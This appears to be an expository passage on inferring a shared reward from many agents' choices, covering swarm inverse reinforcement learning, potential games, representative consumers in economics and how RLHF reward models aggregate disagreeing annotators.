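A flock or swarm can have too many members to analyse one at a time. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2017) reduce the task of inferring a swarm's rewards to a single-agent problem. They assume that all agents follow the same policy and have the same reward function, but each agent applies that function to what it observes nearby, so the agents don't need to receive the same reward.

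The proof relies on the agents being interchangeable. If agents 1 and 2 swap positions in any arrangement of the swarm, agent 2 observes what agent 1 observed, gets the same reward and faces the same future. The new arrangement is therefore worth as much to agent 2 as the original was to agent 1. If the starting positions also don't favour any agent, this symmetry lasts as the swarm moves. Two agents that observe the same thing then have the same expectations about the rest of the swarm, and the observation is worth the same to both, so the observer needs only one value function and one policy for the whole swarm.

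If the group shares one reward, the observer can use an ordinary single-agent method, repeatedly computing the behaviour a candidate reward would produce and adjusting the reward to bring that behaviour closer to the recordings. To compute the behaviour, Šošić and colleagues look for a symmetric Nash equilibrium, a policy that is each agent's best response when all the others follow it too. At first, half of the simulated agents try random actions while the rest follow the best policy found so far, and the number trying random actions then falls to zero. Šošić and colleagues have no proof that this search always converges, but it did in all their simulations.

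The first test used the Vicsek model, in which 200 particles move at a constant speed and each turns towards the average direction of its neighbours, with some random error. The inferred reward was highest for particles aligned with their neighbours, and particles trained on it moved much like the originals. The second test used the Ising model, with a grid of 10,000 atoms that each point up or down and copy the majority of their 24 nearest neighbours. The number of possible arrangements has more than 3,000 digits, but an atom observes only how many neighbours point the other way, so the reward function needs only 25 values, one for each possible count.

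In both tests, using every agent's record gave clearly better results than using one agent's. The gain is smaller than it would be if the records were independent, because neighbours influence each other and their records partly repeat the same information. In the Vicsek model, this dependence weakened with distance between agents.

These tests show that the inferred rewards reproduce the swarm's behaviour, but they can't show that the rewards are correct, because the particles and atoms follow fixed rules and have no true reward to compare with. The inferred reward for atoms was roughly neutral when almost all of an atom's neighbours disagreed with it. Šošić and colleagues consider this reasonable because the neighbours then mostly agree with each other. The atom can flip to agree with them at the next step, so the estimate may partly reflect where a state leads and not only how good that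 state is.

Assuming that players share a policy is stronger than assuming that they share a reward function. A swarm model would treat Dan and Eve, the drivers in Chicken with identical rewards but opposite habits, as two drivers who each go straight half the time. Drivers with Dan and Eve's true rewards could behave that way, but so could drivers who don't care what happens.

### Guessing a stranger's aims from one's own

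A player that meets a stranger has no record of the stranger's choices, but it knows its own reward. If rewards in the group are similar, it can guess that the stranger's gain equals its own. The expected squared error of this guess is 2τ², because both players vary around the group's average. With τ² = 0.1 and σ² = 4, the guess is as accurate as an estimate from watching the stranger for 20 rounds. If the player knew the group's average, guessing that instead would be as accurate as watching for 40 rounds.

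*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to goals. Each player chooses its actions with a neural network that takes as input the state of the game, the player's own goal and its guess about the other player's goal. To improve the guess, the player runs the same network from the other's position, with the two goals swapped, and adjusts the guess to make the other's last action more likely. The players can have different goals, but the method assumes a form of shared tastes, because it treats them as acting alike when they have the same goal.

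In all three games tested, the method did better than methods without an explicit estimate of the other player's goal.

- In the coin game, two partners have a common reward, which rises when they collect coins of either partner's colour and falls when they collect a third colour. Players using the method collected more coins of their partner's colour than of the third. Players using the rival methods collected equal numbers of both, although two of those methods could predict the partner's next move about half the time.
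- In the recipe game, two players compete for ingredients that are enough for only one of them. The method won about 75–80% of games against its rivals.
- In the door game, one partner must stand on a switch to open the door to the other's goal. The method's advantage was smaller here, because a player had to learn both roles before it could use its own policy to interpret the other's actions.

The players inferred the other's goal correctly in about 60–80% of games, usually within the first five steps in the coin and recipe games. Players who were told the other's goal did better. But the goals came from short lists, such as three colours or four recipes, and the two players knew the same games. Raileanu and colleagues leave players who differ from the observer, and new partners after training, to future work.

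*Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, a later paper by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, studies AI agents that help a team of strangers whose reward they don't know. The agents assume that the team shares one reward and try to infer it. Before meeting the team, they train with many simulated partners that have randomly chosen rewards. When they meet a real partner, they compare its actions with those of the simulated partners and give more weight to the rewards of those that acted similarly in similar situations. They have also practised acting on any reward in the training range, so they can use the new estimate without further training.

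Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested the agents in the video game StarCraft, with partners that could be rewarded for keeping their own side healthy, damaging the enemy or some mixture of the two. On one map, they paired the agents with 11 partners and compared the results with those of eight alternatives. The agents got the best result with nine of the partners and earned an average reward of 2.31, compared with 2.07 for the best alternative, a helper that always played aggressively. In another game, the agents adapted within 5 to 10 rounds of training when their partners' aims changed.

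The studies used different games, so these results don't show which method is better. Inferring a stranger's goals from one's own doesn't require a collection of simulated partners, but it depends on the stranger being like oneself. The newer method instead assumes that the stranger resembles at least some of the simulated partners. In StarCraft, the stranger's reward had to be close to some mixture of two known aims. A partner who wanted something else, such as to end the battle quickly, would not fit this assumption.

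### Between one reward and many

An observer doesn't have to choose between pooling the data completely and treating every player separately. Mixture models are one compromise, with a few reward functions for the whole group. Partial pooling is another. It estimates a player's gain as w times the player's own average plus (1 − w) times the group's average. In a large group, the expected squared error is w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ², which is smallest when

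w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n).

This is the shrinkage weight, which pulls each player's estimate towards the group's average. The pull is strong when the player's own data are noisy, and weak when players differ a lot. The table gives the expected squared errors for a large group with σ² = 4 and τ² = 0.1.

| Rounds per player | Separate | Fully pooled | Partially pooled | Weight on own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
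| 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.71 |

If the observer knows τ², partial pooling is never worse than full pooling or no pooling. It helps most at 40 rounds, where the other two methods are equally good. At 10 rounds it is only slightly better than full pooling.

The observer usually has to estimate τ² from the same data. The players' separate averages should have a variance of τ² + σ²/n, so the observer can measure this variance and subtract the noise, σ²/n. With 10 rounds each, the expected variance is 0.5, of which 0.4 is noise. With 1,000 players whose gains are normally distributed, the standard error of the measured variance is about 0.02, and the estimate of τ² is fairly good. With 10 players, the standard error is about 0.24, so the observer can't tell whether the players are identical or differ much more than the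 observer thinks. Pooling helps most in small groups with short records, where it is also hardest to check that pooling is safe.

In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) apply partial pooling to whole reward functions. In their hierarchical model, each demonstration has its own reward function, drawn from a distribution that is also unknown. The observer starts with a broad prior over such distributions and narrows it using all the demonstrations, so each one helps the observer interpret the others. The demonstrations can come from one person doing different tasks or from different people doing the same task with different preferences.

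Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the hierarchical model on random decision problems, with up to 20 tasks and one 50-step demonstration of each. Its policies improved as the number of tasks grew. The policies of a version that assumed one reward function for all tasks slowly got worse, because the added demonstrations came from tasks with different rewards. The test favoured the hierarchical model, since the rewards were drawn from the kind of distribution it assumes.

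Sometimes the observer knows that people are doing the same task in different styles. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, write the reward behind style i as

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢSᵢ,

where R₀ is the reward for the task, Sᵢ is the reward for the style and αᵢ sets how much the style matters. Tennis players all want to win, for example, but some like to rush the net. The method learns both parts together with an adversarial method like Yu and colleagues', and penalises large style rewards so that R₀ explains as much of the behaviour as possible.

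In simulations, Chen, Paleja and colleagues could compare the estimates with the true rewards. One task was to balance a pendulum, with 20 styles that mostly kept it at different angles. The other was to move a one-legged robot forward, and the robot either hopped or crawled. The table shows correlations with the true task reward.

| Task | Shared and individual parts | One pooled reward |
|---|---|---|
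| Pendulum | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| One-legged robot | 0.943 | 0.89 |

The pooled reward mixed the task with some of the styles, and this did much more damage with 20 styles than with two. Separating the task from the styles also improved the estimates of the pendulum styles. Their average correlation with the true styles was 0.78, compared with 0.64 when each style's reward was trained separately. The evidence for this second improvement is weaker (P = 0.043 in a one-tailed test).

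In one test, ten people guided a robot arm through three kinds of table tennis stroke. The robot learned all three strokes and hit 83% of the balls. The learned task reward was also higher for the participants' successful returns than for altered recordings in which the ball did not go back. However, the observer had to label each demonstration with its stroke, and nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

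The boundary between task and style depends partly on the method. Adding something to R₀ and subtracting it from every style's contribution leaves all the total rewards unchanged, so behaviour can't determine where the boundary lies. The penalty assigns whatever the styles have in common to the task. In the pendulum test, some styles leaned left and others right, which made upright look like the goal. If all 20 had leaned left, the method would probably have included leaning left in the task.

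### When pooling is a good bet

The best reason to pool is knowing, from outside the data, that the players share a design or incentives. Copies of one program with the same built-in reward don't differ in reward (τ² = 0), so pooling them is right however long the observer watches. Shared incentives are weaker evidence of a shared reward. Bidders in an auction may all want profit, but in Hausladen and colleagues' public goods games, some participants gave nothing while others kept giving, even though everyone in a given game faced the same rules. Equal payments make players' rewards similar only if the players care more about money than about anything else.

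Without such knowledge, the case for pooling depends on having little data per player. An observer who expects τ² to be about 0.1 and has ten rounds from each player should pool fully or almost fully. They should reconsider as they collect more rounds from each player, because the pooled estimate's error never falls much below τ².

Random assignment to roles or partners also helps, because it makes players in different positions exchangeable. Suppose half the players in the running game have gains of G = 2 against a cooperator and H = 1 against a defector, while the other half have G = 1 and H = 0. The observer sees each player with only one partner, who cooperates in either 50% or 90% of rounds. If a coin toss decides who meets which partner, each partner will meet both kinds of player. With η = 1 and enough rounds, averaging the players' log-odds for each partner and solving the two equations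 gives G = 1.5 and H = 0.5, the correct group averages.

If the players choose their partners, the less selfish half may all pick the more cooperative partner. The same calculation then gives G = 0.75 and H = 2.25. The observer would conclude that these players gain more by defecting against defectors than against cooperators, but the opposite is true of each of them.

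## When one reward predicts play but misstates what players want

Two selfish players in the running game behave exactly like a team whose members both like mutual defection best. An observer who assumes the players have a common reward will therefore find one that fits their choices perfectly but does not match what they want. Pooling more data makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

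### A common reward that fits selfish players

In an exact potential game, one function V of the outcome records every player's gain from changing its own action. For any player i, any two of its actions a and b, and any actions s of its co-players,

V(a, s) − V(b, s) = rᵢ(a, s) − rᵢ(b, s).

Monderer and Shapley introduced the idea in *Potential Games* (1996) and called V the potential, which is unrelated to the potential used in shaping. The running game has one:

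| Outcome | Row's reward | Column's reward | Potential V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Only Row defects | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Only Column defects | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 2 if the other player cooperates, as V rises from 0 to 2, and gains 1 if the other defects, as V rises from 2 to 3.

If two teammates both valued each outcome at V, they would gain exactly as much by defecting as the selfish players do. They would therefore make the same choices as the selfish players, whether they always take the best action or follow the logit rule.

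An observer who assumes a common reward will conclude that both players like mutual defection best, although each ranks it third of the four outcomes. A helper who arranges the outcome with the highest V gives each player a reward of 1 when each could have had 3. V ranks the outcomes in the reverse order of their total rewards.

Subtracting V from Row's true reward leaves 3 whenever Column cooperates and −2 whenever Column defects, whatever Row does. So the error is a case of h, the part of a reward that depends only on the co-players' actions. The error always takes this form when a common reward gets every gain right. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) restates the general result that two games give the players the same gains exactly when they differ by a game in which no player's action affects that player's own reward.

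V is more misleading here than setting h to zero would be. It has to represent both players' gains with one number, so it also counts each player's gains as the other's. When Column defects alone, V is 2 because Column gains 2 by defecting, but Row gets nothing.

Whether the helper goes wrong depends on how much a player benefits from its partner's cooperation beyond what V includes. Mutual cooperation is better for both players if this benefit is more than 3, and in the running game it is 5. For the player described earlier who dislikes its partner's cooperation, the benefit is −1, and V correctly ranks mutual defection first. Both kinds of player make the same choices, so a perfect fit is evidence that V will predict those choices but not that it describes the players' welfare. Candogan and colleagues show that changing only the non-strategic part of a game can make its equilibria coincide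 with its Pareto-optimal outcomes.

If the players really are a team, though, the same estimate is right. Each player's gains relate outcomes that differ in that player's own action, so Row's and Column's gains together link all four outcomes and determine the common reward up to a constant. Assuming a common reward supplies exactly the information about h that choices lack, so the assumption is very useful for a real team but harmful when the players' rewards differ.

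### Testing whether a common reward can fit

Some games have no potential. Monderer and Shapley test for one using cycles of four outcomes, in which two players take turns changing their actions and then changing them back. A potential exists if and only if the gains of the players who move sum to zero around every such cycle.

In the running game, both players start by cooperating. Row defects and gains 2, then Column defects and gains 1. Row goes back to cooperating and loses 1, then Column does the same and loses 2. These changes sum to 2 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 0, so a common reward can fit.

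In matching pennies, Row wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, while Column does the opposite. If both coins start on heads and the players alternate turning over their own coin, with Row going first, each move turns that player's win into a loss and lowers their payoff by 2. After four moves, both coins are back on heads, and these changes sum to −8. A common reward would have to fall at every move and still end where it began, which is impossible.

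An observer can detect this failure only by seeing the players with different partners. In equilibrium both players choose at random, as would a team indifferent between all outcomes. More generally, a common reward can fit any single group of players who make independent logit choices in a one-shot game, so a perfect fit to one group is no evidence that its members are a team. For example, if Row defects 82% of the time and Column 27%, with η = 1, a common reward that adds 1.5 when Row defects and subtracts 1 when Column defects will reproduce both frequencies.

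With varied partners, the observer can estimate each player's gain from defecting against a cooperator (G) and against a defector (H), and run the test. For two players with two actions each, the gains sum to zero when G − H is the same for both players. In a symmetric game of this size, players with the same tastes have the same G and H, so they always pass, even if their interests conflict. In the milder version of Chicken, where G = 1 and H = −1, the potential is 1 if exactly one driver goes straight and 0 otherwise. A helper who used this potential as the drivers' shared reward would be indifferent between both drivers swerving, which is worth 3 to each, and a crash, which is worth 0.

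The test is harder to pass when players have more actions. A game between two players with two actions each has eight rewards. Candogan and colleagues' formulas divide these eight dimensions into four that are non-strategic, three that belong to the potential and one that is harmonic, their term for conflict of the matching-pennies kind. With ten actions each, the split is 20, 99 and 81, so a game must meet 81 independent conditions to have a potential. Rock-paper-scissors fails the test with only three actions, although its players have the same tastes. Hino (2011) gives a simpler condition that makes the test much quicker to compute in large games.

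The result is also less clear with real data. After 100 rounds with a constant cooperator and 100 with a constant defector, the standard error of the sum for two players in the running game is about 0.5. An observer would easily notice a sum of −8 but could miss one of −0.5. Differences in η can also cause a false failure. If Column has η = 2 and the observer assumes 1, Column's gains look twice as large and the sum is −1.

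A common reward can also fit a game that is almost a potential game. Candogan and colleagues prove that if no reward differs by more than ε between two games, then no player in one game can gain more than 2ε by deviating from an equilibrium of the other. So if a game's rewards are within 0.1 of a potential game's, no real player can gain more than 0.2 by deviating from an equilibrium of the fitted team game.

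### When a market looks like one consumer

Economists face a similar problem when they treat the consumers in a market as a single consumer. Suppose two households each spend 20% of any extra income on food, though one always spends 10 more than the other. Moving 100 from one household to the other doesn't change their total spending on food, so an analyst can predict it from prices and their combined income alone. If one household instead spends 40% of any extra income on food, moving 100 to it from the other raises the total by 20, so the analyst also needs to know how the income is divided.

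Gorman (1953, 1961) worked out the general condition under which total demand depends only on prices and total income. This happens if and only if all consumers' Engel curves, which show how spending on a good changes with income at given prices, are straight lines with a common slope (Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues, 2015, *Revealed Preference and Aggregation*). When the condition holds, a representative consumer also exists, whose preferences can serve as a measure of social welfare. But Cherchye and colleagues report that studies of household data have found strong evidence against the condition.

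Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, reach a similarly restrictive result for a representative whose preferences share the structure of the preferences it represents. Such a representative can exist only if everyone's utility is linear in what they receive and any parameter that distinguishes people's preferences, such as risk aversion, enters as a separate added term.

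Total demand can look like one person's choices under much weaker conditions. The total purchases only need to satisfy the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference, the test used earlier for individual shoppers. Cherchye and colleagues call this hypothetical person a positive representative consumer, who describes demand but not necessarily welfare. They quote Gorman's remark that this consumer is "as likely as not to be radiantly happy when those he represents are miserable".

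Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, made this a central objection to the macroeconomics of the time. In his example, two people both prefer what they buy under the second of two budgets, but a representative whose purchases always equal their combined purchases prefers the first. Kirman credits Jerison with the first numerical example, from 1984. He concludes that economists can't use the representative's preferences to decide which of two policies is better.

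A representative consumer's welfare can differ greatly from that of the consumers it represents. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, constructed an economy with two consumers who have equal incomes. If one price doubles, each needs 75% more income to be as well off as before, but their representative needs only 12% more. If incomes rise by 50% when the price doubles, both consumers are worse off while the representative is better off.

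The calculation raises the price in small steps and, at each step, adds enough income to cover the extra cost of what people are still buying. Partway through, one consumer needs slightly more income than the other, so equal incomes leave that consumer a little short. Jerison's consumers buy much less of the good as soon as they fall below their original level of welfare. The calculation then goes wrong by adding less income when they buy less, even though they are buying less because they are worse off.

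These are unusual consumers, and Jerison shows that the possible error is smaller for more ordinary ones. If the representative always splits its income equally between two goods, the compensation it needs for a doubled price is within about 6% of what the real consumers need. In his examples based on standard growth models, the gap is below 3.4%. Kirman thought the representative agent deserved "a decent burial", but Jerison replied that banishing it would go too far. Kirman is right that a good fit doesn't guarantee agreement about welfare, but Jerison's bounds give an analyst some idea of how large the disagreement can be.

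No such bound exists for games, even with perfect records of every individual's choices. Each player chooses only part of the outcome, so those records leave h unknown. Shoppers, by contrast, choose whole bundles, so an analyst with individual receipts can learn each person's preferences and avoid the errors that come from aggregating purchases.

In economics, if a planner distributes income optimally at all prices, total demand is that of one consumer with the planner's preferences. But the converse is false, as Jerison (2023) shows in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*. Total demand can look like one consumer's even when the distribution of income is not optimal by any measure of social welfare.

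Aggregate models can still forecast well. In *Estimating HANK for Central Banks*, Acharya, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared a prominent model with many different households against an older one with a single representative household. The newer model was notably less accurate on real activity. They found its consumption forecasts especially disappointing, because the models differed mainly in how they treated household consumption. The comparison shows that describing people more realistically isn't enough to make a model predict better, but it covers only two models, so it doesn't show that modelling differences between people makes forecasts worse in general.

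### Checks on a shared reward

An observer who has fitted one reward to a group can check it for errors in several ways, and which check to use depends on which error would matter.

The easiest check is to fit the reward to some rounds, predict the rest and score each player separately. Suppose nine players gain 1 by defecting against a constant defector, while a tenth loses 1. With η = 1, the nine defect 73% of the time and the tenth 27%, so the pooled rate is 68%. The pooled model's average prediction error (log-loss) is 0.62, better than the 0.69 of a coin toss, but its error for the tenth player is 0.95, which is worse. This check detects players whose gains differ from the group's, but it can't detect errors in the reward that leave behaviour unchanged.

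Testing the estimate with new partners shows whether it depends on the old ones, as it did for the drivers in Fu and colleagues' version of Chicken. Suppose the observer fits a common reward to two players in the running game who each defect 77% of the time, and assumes that the gain from defecting doesn't depend on the partner. The estimate then predicts that a player will also defect 77% of the time against a partner who always cooperates, but the true rate is 88%. The potential V would pass this test with every possible partner, so passing it doesn't show that the players are a team.

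An observer can distinguish a team from selfish players by penalizing only one player for the other's choices. Suppose the observer charges Row 3 whenever Column defects. A selfish Column ignores this and still defects 88% of the time against a cooperator and 73% against a defector. If the players were a team, Row's loss would also be Column's, and these rates would fall to 27% and 12%. The observer has to know that the charge lowers Row's reward by 3 and that Column knows about it.

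Rules that let a player influence its partner can also reveal h. With the tit-for-tat partner described earlier, a selfish player does best by always cooperating. A player who valued outcomes at V would get 0 by always cooperating and 29 by always defecting. So the selfish player cooperates and the other defects, although they behaved identically in the one-shot game.

The economic evidence also supports testing under new rules. Kirman describes a model by Kupiec and Sharpe in which new limits on borrowing to buy shares affect only some investors. The representative investor who fitted the market before the change no longer fits it, so an analyst who relied on that investor would misjudge the effect of the limits. Snow and Krishnamurthy's designer already watches people play under many different rules and could use the same records for this test.

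Switching a player's role shows whether their reward depends on the role. Suppose a player in matching pennies has always had the role that wins when the coins match, and has learned to show heads because their partner usually does. If the observer then switches the player to the other role with the same partner, a player who wants to win will show tails, while one who likes matching coins will keep showing heads. This check doesn't help in the running game, because the two roles are identical.

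Finally, the observer can ask players about things they don't control. A selfish player who is about to defect would rather its partner cooperated, because the player then gets 5 instead of 1. A player who valued outcomes at V would rather the partner defected, because that player then gets 3 instead of 2. One honest answer distinguishes them. To measure the difference, the observer can ask how much money would make mutual defection as good as mutual cooperation. If the rewards are in money, the selfish player would need 2, whereas the other would already prefer mutual defection.

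People may not answer honestly, especially if someone will act on their answers. If an arbitrator promised Row its favourite outcome, Row would ask to defect while Column cooperates, so the arbitrator should ask Row to compare specific outcomes, not just name a favourite. Letting players choose between partners gives them a reason to answer truthfully. But neither method shows whether 2 units of money matter as much to one player as to another.

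### Matching the assumption to its use

The table shows when one reward is good enough for each of the three uses of an estimate. T marks a theorem or a proven counterexample, and J marks a judgement. "Unsafe" means the estimate can fail even with unlimited data. The entries for games assume logit choice with a known η and players who correctly predict each other.

| What the observer knows | Predicting the same players, partners and rules | Predicting with new partners or rules | Choosing outcomes for the players |
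|---|---|---|---|
| A common reward fits one fixed group | Safe (T) | Unsafe (T) | Unsafe (T) |
| A common reward matches every player's gains | Safe (T) | Safe for partners, unsafe for rules (T) | Unsafe (T) |
| The players really have a common reward, and the observer knows all their gains | Safe (T) | Safe for partners (T), and for rules whose effects on reward are clear (J) | Safe (T) |
| The players have the same tastes, and the observer knows all their gains | Safe (T) | Safe for partners (T), and for rules whose effects on reward are clear (J) | Unsafe (T) |
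| Rewards are similar, with few rounds per player | Usually worth pooling (J) | Reasonable if the data include varied partners (J) | Too risky without direct questions (J) |
| A market meets Gorman's conditions | Safe (T) | Safe if income moves between people (T) | Safe for comparing totals (T) |
| One consumer fits a market's total demand, but Gorman's conditions fail | Safe while incomes follow the same pattern (T) | Unsafe (T) | Unsafe (T), though the error is often small (J) |

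Deciding which row applies also takes judgement. An engineer who gave several robots the same team reward knows they share it, but someone who only watches the robots in one-shot games can't be sure of this, even if a shared reward fits their play perfectly. An observer who can make only one extra check should test the players with new partners if the aim is to forecast play, and ask the players about each other's actions if the aim is to help them.

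## Learning human values from the choices of many people

Chatbot developers make the shared-reward assumption on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model, usually a neural network, to give answers scores that account for these choices, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The standard reward model uses the logit rule with η = 1 and applies the same reward function to every annotator.

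Learning values from annotators' choices is in one way easier than inferring rewards from a game. Annotators choose between whole answers, so no co-player's action hides part of what they value. But annotators disagree, and the training data often don't record who made which choice.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if annotators disagree but compare every pair of options equally often, a single reward function fitted to unlimited data ranks the options by their average win rate against the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot.

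Suppose 60% of annotators rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A.

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

B has the highest average, so it gets the highest reward, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. Fitting the logit rule to these win rates gives rewards of about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but only 40% do. A developer who checked the predictions pair by pair would notice the misfit.

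Whether B is the wrong winner depends on the standard. A wins under majority rule because it beats each of the others, while B wins under Borda count because nobody ranks it last. Either could win on average utility. If the minority values B at 10, C at 5 and A at 0, and the majority values A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, A averages 6 and B averages 4.6. If the majority values B at 9 instead, B wins with an average of 9.4, but every annotator still makes the same choices. Developers can therefore choose between rival standards without knowing it, which is not by itself an error.

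B's win also depends on C. Without C, A would win by 60% to 40%. A would also win if annotators compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared either with C, so whoever chooses which pairs to show can decide the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training objectives that approximate other voting rules, including some that favour an option that beats all others head to head.

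Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count can reward dishonest annotators. If the majority in the example claimed to rank C above B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5. A would then win with 0.6, as the majority wanted.

The learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility if annotators' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. The same-distribution assumption fails when a few people care a great deal about one option. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 by reading about it, while the other 20% gain 20. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 on average, but 80%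 of comparisons go against it. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Their method gives each answer a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single number. A developer can take a wide distribution as a sign that people may be judging the answer by different standards. They tested the method on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which standard each judgment used. The test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgment scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of cases. One version of the new method did so in 32% of cases when it used average rewards, but in 13% when it scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution.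 Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

The improvement came from the cautious scoring, which helps prevent harmful answers but would not help the low-income students. With the numbers above, mentioning the grant scores −1 at worst and leaving it out scores 0 at worst, so a cautious chatbot would leave it out too.

### Estimating the average from anonymous choices

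Most of the later work aims for average utility, but a win rate doesn't determine that average. If everyone gains 1 from getting x instead of y, 73% of choices favour x. If half the annotators gain 4 and the other half lose 2, the average gain is still 1, but only 55% of choices favour x.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous comparisons are not enough to learn the average reward. It also extends the Borda result to direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so skipping that model doesn't avoid the problem.

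*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) makes the problem solvable by assuming that annotators' rewards are spread symmetrically around the average. For every annotator whose gain from x is 2 above the average, there is another whose gain is 2 below it, so the majority prefers whichever option has the higher average reward. The proof needs this symmetry for the differences between options, not just for each option separately. The method looks for the reward function that correctly predicts the most individual choices, regardless of how confident each prediction is. In the three-option example, it would rank A first, then B, then C.

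They also show how the usual method distorts the average. If rewards are linear in some features, and the differences between the compared answers follow a normal distribution, the usual estimate is a weighted average that gives undecided people more weight. An annotator's weight depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first answer. Someone who picks the same answer 95% of the time counts about a fifth as much as someone who picks at random.

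Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on simulated annotators modelled on real people, without making their preferences symmetric. The angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from 63° with the usual method to 41°, which is still a large error. The share of comparisons on which the estimate disagreed with the population's average preference fell from 12% to 8%.

Symmetry is a strong assumption, and the example that Aouad and colleagues use to motivate their method violates it. In a version of that example, 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose 10. People lose 2.3 on average, but the option still wins 51% of comparisons, so the usual method chooses it. The sign estimator would choose it too, because it follows the majority. The estimator corrects for differences in how strongly people feel only when strong feelings are equally common on both sides.

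### Response times

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, measure the strength of annotators' preferences by how long they take to choose. In their model, an annotator accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches b or −b, then chooses x if it reached b and y if it reached −b. The evidence drifts at a rate equal to the gain from choosing x over y, so people with strong preferences decide faster. With b = 1, a decision takes 0.76 units of time on average if the gain is 1, and 0.33 if it is 3.

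The observer records each choice as +1 or −1 and multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time t. For quick answers, the weight is about b/t − 1/b. If b = 1, a choice made after 0.2 units of time counts about four times as much as one made after 0.5. Echenique and colleagues prove that the average of these products approaches the population's average gain as the data grow. This holds even if each annotator makes only one choice, and preferences don't have to be symmetric. The observer can also estimate b, mainly from the fastest answers.

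They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They first estimated each person's preferences separately and averaged them, then tried to recover that average from a sample of anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, the new method's estimate was about 3.6° from that average, compared with about 6.5° for the usual method. Both errors are small, so response times made little practical difference, perhaps because the model had only two features. In simulations where people differed more, the new method's error kept shrinking as data accumulated, but the usual method's error stopped falling.

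The key assumption is that everyone has the same b, the amount of evidence they need before deciding. A more cautious annotator would take longer and could seem to care less. When people compare chatbot answers, longer texts also take longer to read, so the observer has to separate reading time from decision time. The standard datasets don't include response times, although Echenique and colleagues argue that they would be almost free to collect.

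### Different tastes or different reliability

An annotator who keeps choosing the same answer may care a lot about the difference or may just make few mistakes. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) assume that such annotators make few mistakes. In their model, everyone has the same reward function r, multiplied by a scale that depends on characteristics such as age and education. The scale plays the role of η, and they interpret it as rationality or expertise. Their method alternates between improving its estimates of the reward and the scale.

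They applied it to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Compared with the baseline group, the estimated scale was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64 and 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models. It was 0.08 lower for people unsure whether they had used one directly. The confidence intervals are narrow, such as 0.277 to 0.289 for the older group.

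These intervals measure uncertainty only if everyone has the same reward. If older people's tastes were simply closer to the fitted reward, their choices would follow it more consistently, and the model would assign them higher rationality. Someone with the opposite tastes would get a negative scale, which Liu and colleagues describe as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. A minority could appear irrational because the model has no other way to represent disagreement.

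The assumption also affects how much each person's preferences count. Suppose one annotator chooses x over y 73% of the time and another does 95% of the time. Aouad and colleagues would infer gains of about 1 and 3, so the second annotator would have about three times as much influence on the average. Liu and colleagues would infer the same gain for both and a higher scale for the second. Both explanations fit the choices equally well, as in games where η is unknown.

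### Finding types and adapting to individuals

A developer could try to learn several reward functions instead of one, but pairwise comparisons may not reveal which types of annotator there are. An and Du cite Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), who argue that pairwise comparisons can be insufficient when preferences differ in unobserved ways, and that annotators may need to give richer feedback, such as choices among three answers.

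For example, suppose half the people in one population rank A over B over C and half rank C over B over A, while in another population all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair of options splits 50–50 in both populations, so no number of anonymous comparisons can distinguish them. Full rankings would. Two comparisons from each person would also help, because everyone in the first population who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while only a third of such people in the second do.

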